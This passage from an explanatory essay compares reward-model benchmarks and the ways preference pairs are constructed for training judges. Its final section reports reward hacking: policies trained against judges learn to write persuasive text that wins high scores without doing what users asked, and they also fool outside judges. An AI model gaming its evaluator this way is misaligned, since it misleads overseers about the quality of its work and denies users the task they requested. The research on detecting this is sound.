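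One of their examples shows how small the differences are. A correct answer gives Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The wrong answer is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, and it scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Two reward models tested on both benchmarks make the contrast plain. RM-Bench scores here are averages over all the combinations of presentation.

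| Reward model | RewardBench reasoning | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.4% | 63.2% | 54.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 86.3% | 60.2% | 56.9% |

Random guessing scores 50% in every column. The models that could tell a reference solution from a failed one on RewardBench could barely tell a correct solution from a failed one when the same model had written both in the same style.

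In October 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best average score, 70.1%. It scored 95.7% on safety but 54.5% on code, and 46.6% on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate presentation. By June 2026, the 8B model trained with DynaCF averaged 74.2% and scored 54.4% on those pairs.

RM-Bench scores also seem to predict the performance of trained policies a little better than RewardBench scores do. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but the comparison covered only four reward models and neither correlation is statistically significant.

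### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

Guessing scores 25% on RewardBench 2 because only one of the four answers is good. The ties category is scored differently. The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, with the reward model that has the highest average in their current results.

| Category | Source of the worse answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
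|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Answers to altered prompts | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | Answers that comply when they should not | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factuality | Natural errors and requested ones | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | Natural wrong solutions | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | Natural answers that fail a programmed check | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Ties | Wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2 | 81.1 |

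The focus category's pairs are built the same way as the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs, and the best reward models have almost solved this category. The precise instructions category contains requests such as "Answer without the letter u", and the same model gets a third of those prompts wrong. Both categories test instruction following, but an answer on a neighbouring topic is easy to spot, while a forbidden letter may appear only once in 300 words. So the "covered" mark for altered instructions in the first row of the coverage table applies to the gist of a request, but may not apply to its details.

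Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two mixtures of preference data. One mixture was better for focus and safety, the other for factuality, and combining them gave the best average. On mathematics, the choice of starting model mattered far more than the data. This suggests that some of a judge's weaknesses may remain whatever pairs it is trained on, if the underlying model can't do the task.

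To see which categories matter in use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks. A model's average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Factuality was the best single predictor. Focus was one of the weaker predictors, though they note that none of the other benchmarks directly test whether an answer stays on topic.

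### Scoring answers that are equally good

A typical prompt in the ties category is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven equally good right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right ones. For example, if it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "pink" 0.5, it passes because the spread among right answers is 0.4 and the gap to the wrong one is 1.1. If "green" had scored 1.0, the spread would be 1.0 and the gap 0.5, so it would fail.

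A constructed pair always has a winner, so a judge trained on such pairs gets no practice at judging two answers equal. Researchers often exclude ties from testing too. Wang and colleagues removed tied votes from MT-Bench because their judge has to pick A or B. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) studies judges that pick the best of four answers. It drops the 102 ties from RewardBench 2 because they don't suit that task, leaving 1,763 prompts.

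### When a new construction is enough

A developer might reply that each of these gaps can be closed with a new way of constructing pairs. For several rows of the table, the benchmarks provide a construction that would work.

Liu and colleagues built pairs for RM-Bench in which the worse answer is a needless refusal. They took questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and got the refusals by giving GPT-4o a system prompt that made it over-cautious. The better answer is GPT-4o's normal reply.

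**Concision.** The pairs could look like an example from EvalPlanner, in which a user asks for a restaurant's name and type. One answer gives exactly those, while the other adds the location and price range. FBI's edits for "doing more" produce the same kind of fault automatically.

For the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sorted natural answers into right and wrong with the same kind of programmed check that NVIDIA used for its training pairs.

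EvalPlanner's training data combined altered-instruction pairs with mathematics pairs that had known answers. The resulting judge beat a leading model by up to 13% on FollowBenchEval, a test that Saha and colleagues built from prompts with several layers of requirements.

Developers have to notice a missing quality difference before they can construct pairs that cover it. Doddapaneni and colleagues drew up their 22 categories from failures that researchers already knew about. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned not to report types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it was trained on, which suggests that even a longer list of constructions can teach a judge to ignore whatever isn't on it.

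### Differences nobody can degrade on purpose

**Errors that the generator can't identify** are the hardest case. Suppose the model that writes the pairs has learned that Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake", for which historians have found no evidence. The anecdote will appear as fact in the chosen answer. If the model then inserts an error by replacing the anecdote with a denial that she said it, the correct answer becomes the rejected one. A model can only insert errors that it can identify as errors, so the false claims it treats as true never appear as errors in the rejected answers.

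An outside check can catch some of these. RM-Bench used unit tests for code, known answers for mathematics, and human annotators for chat. The check in RewardBench 2's factuality category is weaker, because the two language models that do the checking may make the same factual error. The judge is another weak point. Zeng and colleagues warn that a GPT-4 judge may have an unfair advantage on bad answers that GPT-4 wrote. The same advantage would make a judge look better on errors from its own model family than on other errors.

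Pairs that teach **taste** are hard to construct for a different reason. A developer can make a poem worse by filling it with clichés, and people would mostly agree with the label. But a judge trained on such pairs learns to penalize clichés, which doesn't help it choose between two good poems. Zeng and colleagues deliberately excluded such choices from LLMBar, changing or discarding any pair where neither answer was objectively better. This made their labels reliable, but it also means the benchmark can't measure a judge's taste. Training pairs built the same way have the same limit.

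Named aspects of tone, such as friendliness, are easier to degrade, although that doesn't settle how friendly a reply should be.

**Honest uncertainty**, such as "I don't know", is better than a wrong guess and worse than a correct answer. With an answer key, a developer could build all three answers and rank them accordingly, giving three pairs per question. Without one, the generator would have to identify when uncertainty is warranted. Nobody seems to have trained a judge this way.

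In **long multi-step work**, whether an error makes a response worse depends on the steps that follow it. An error in the third of twenty steps may ruin the result, or the model may notice and repair it in the seventh. To label the pair, a developer therefore has to run the remaining steps again and check the outcome. Malik and colleagues list evaluations of web agents, which carry out tasks on websites, separately from general benchmarks.

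### Judges under pressure from a policy

A benchmark has a fixed set of answers, but a judge that supplies the training signal scores a policy that changes in response to its verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges during policy training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained the judges on 100,000 examples from the Tülu 3 preference data, labeled by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Because the labels are AI feedback, the results are only indirect evidence about judges trained on constructed pairs.

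The judges were fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning and others gave only a score. The two kinds performed similarly on held-out answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9.

Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train policies and found that the judges' similar scores had been misleading. Policies trained against the judges without reasoning soon received almost the highest possible reward, while gpt-oss-120b rated their answers lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. When policies were trained against the reasoning judges, their scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b rose, so the training appeared to work.

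When the researchers read one such policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that persuades a judge that the answer is good. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Its answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8B policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies that started from two other models did not do as well there. The trick still fooled gpt-oss-120b when the judge's prompt included rules describing it.

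None of the constructions described here takes its rejected answers from a model that had learned what a judge rewards. Those answers come from models that tried to answer or followed an instruction to fail. Altered-instruction pairs might offer some protection against such a model, since they teach a judge to reject a fluent answer that doesn't do the task. But an off-target answer contains no argument that it is correct, and nobody seems to have trained a policy against a judge trained on these pairs to test this.

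A developer could collect the answers that the judge wrongly scored highly and use them as rejected answers in the next round of training, with the starting model's ordinary answers as the chosen ones. The labels would almost certainly be correct, because the rejected answers plainly don't do what the user asked. However, each round would cover only the kinds of bad answer that the last policy produced, and the developer would have to read the answers to find them, since the judge's scores keep rising despite them.
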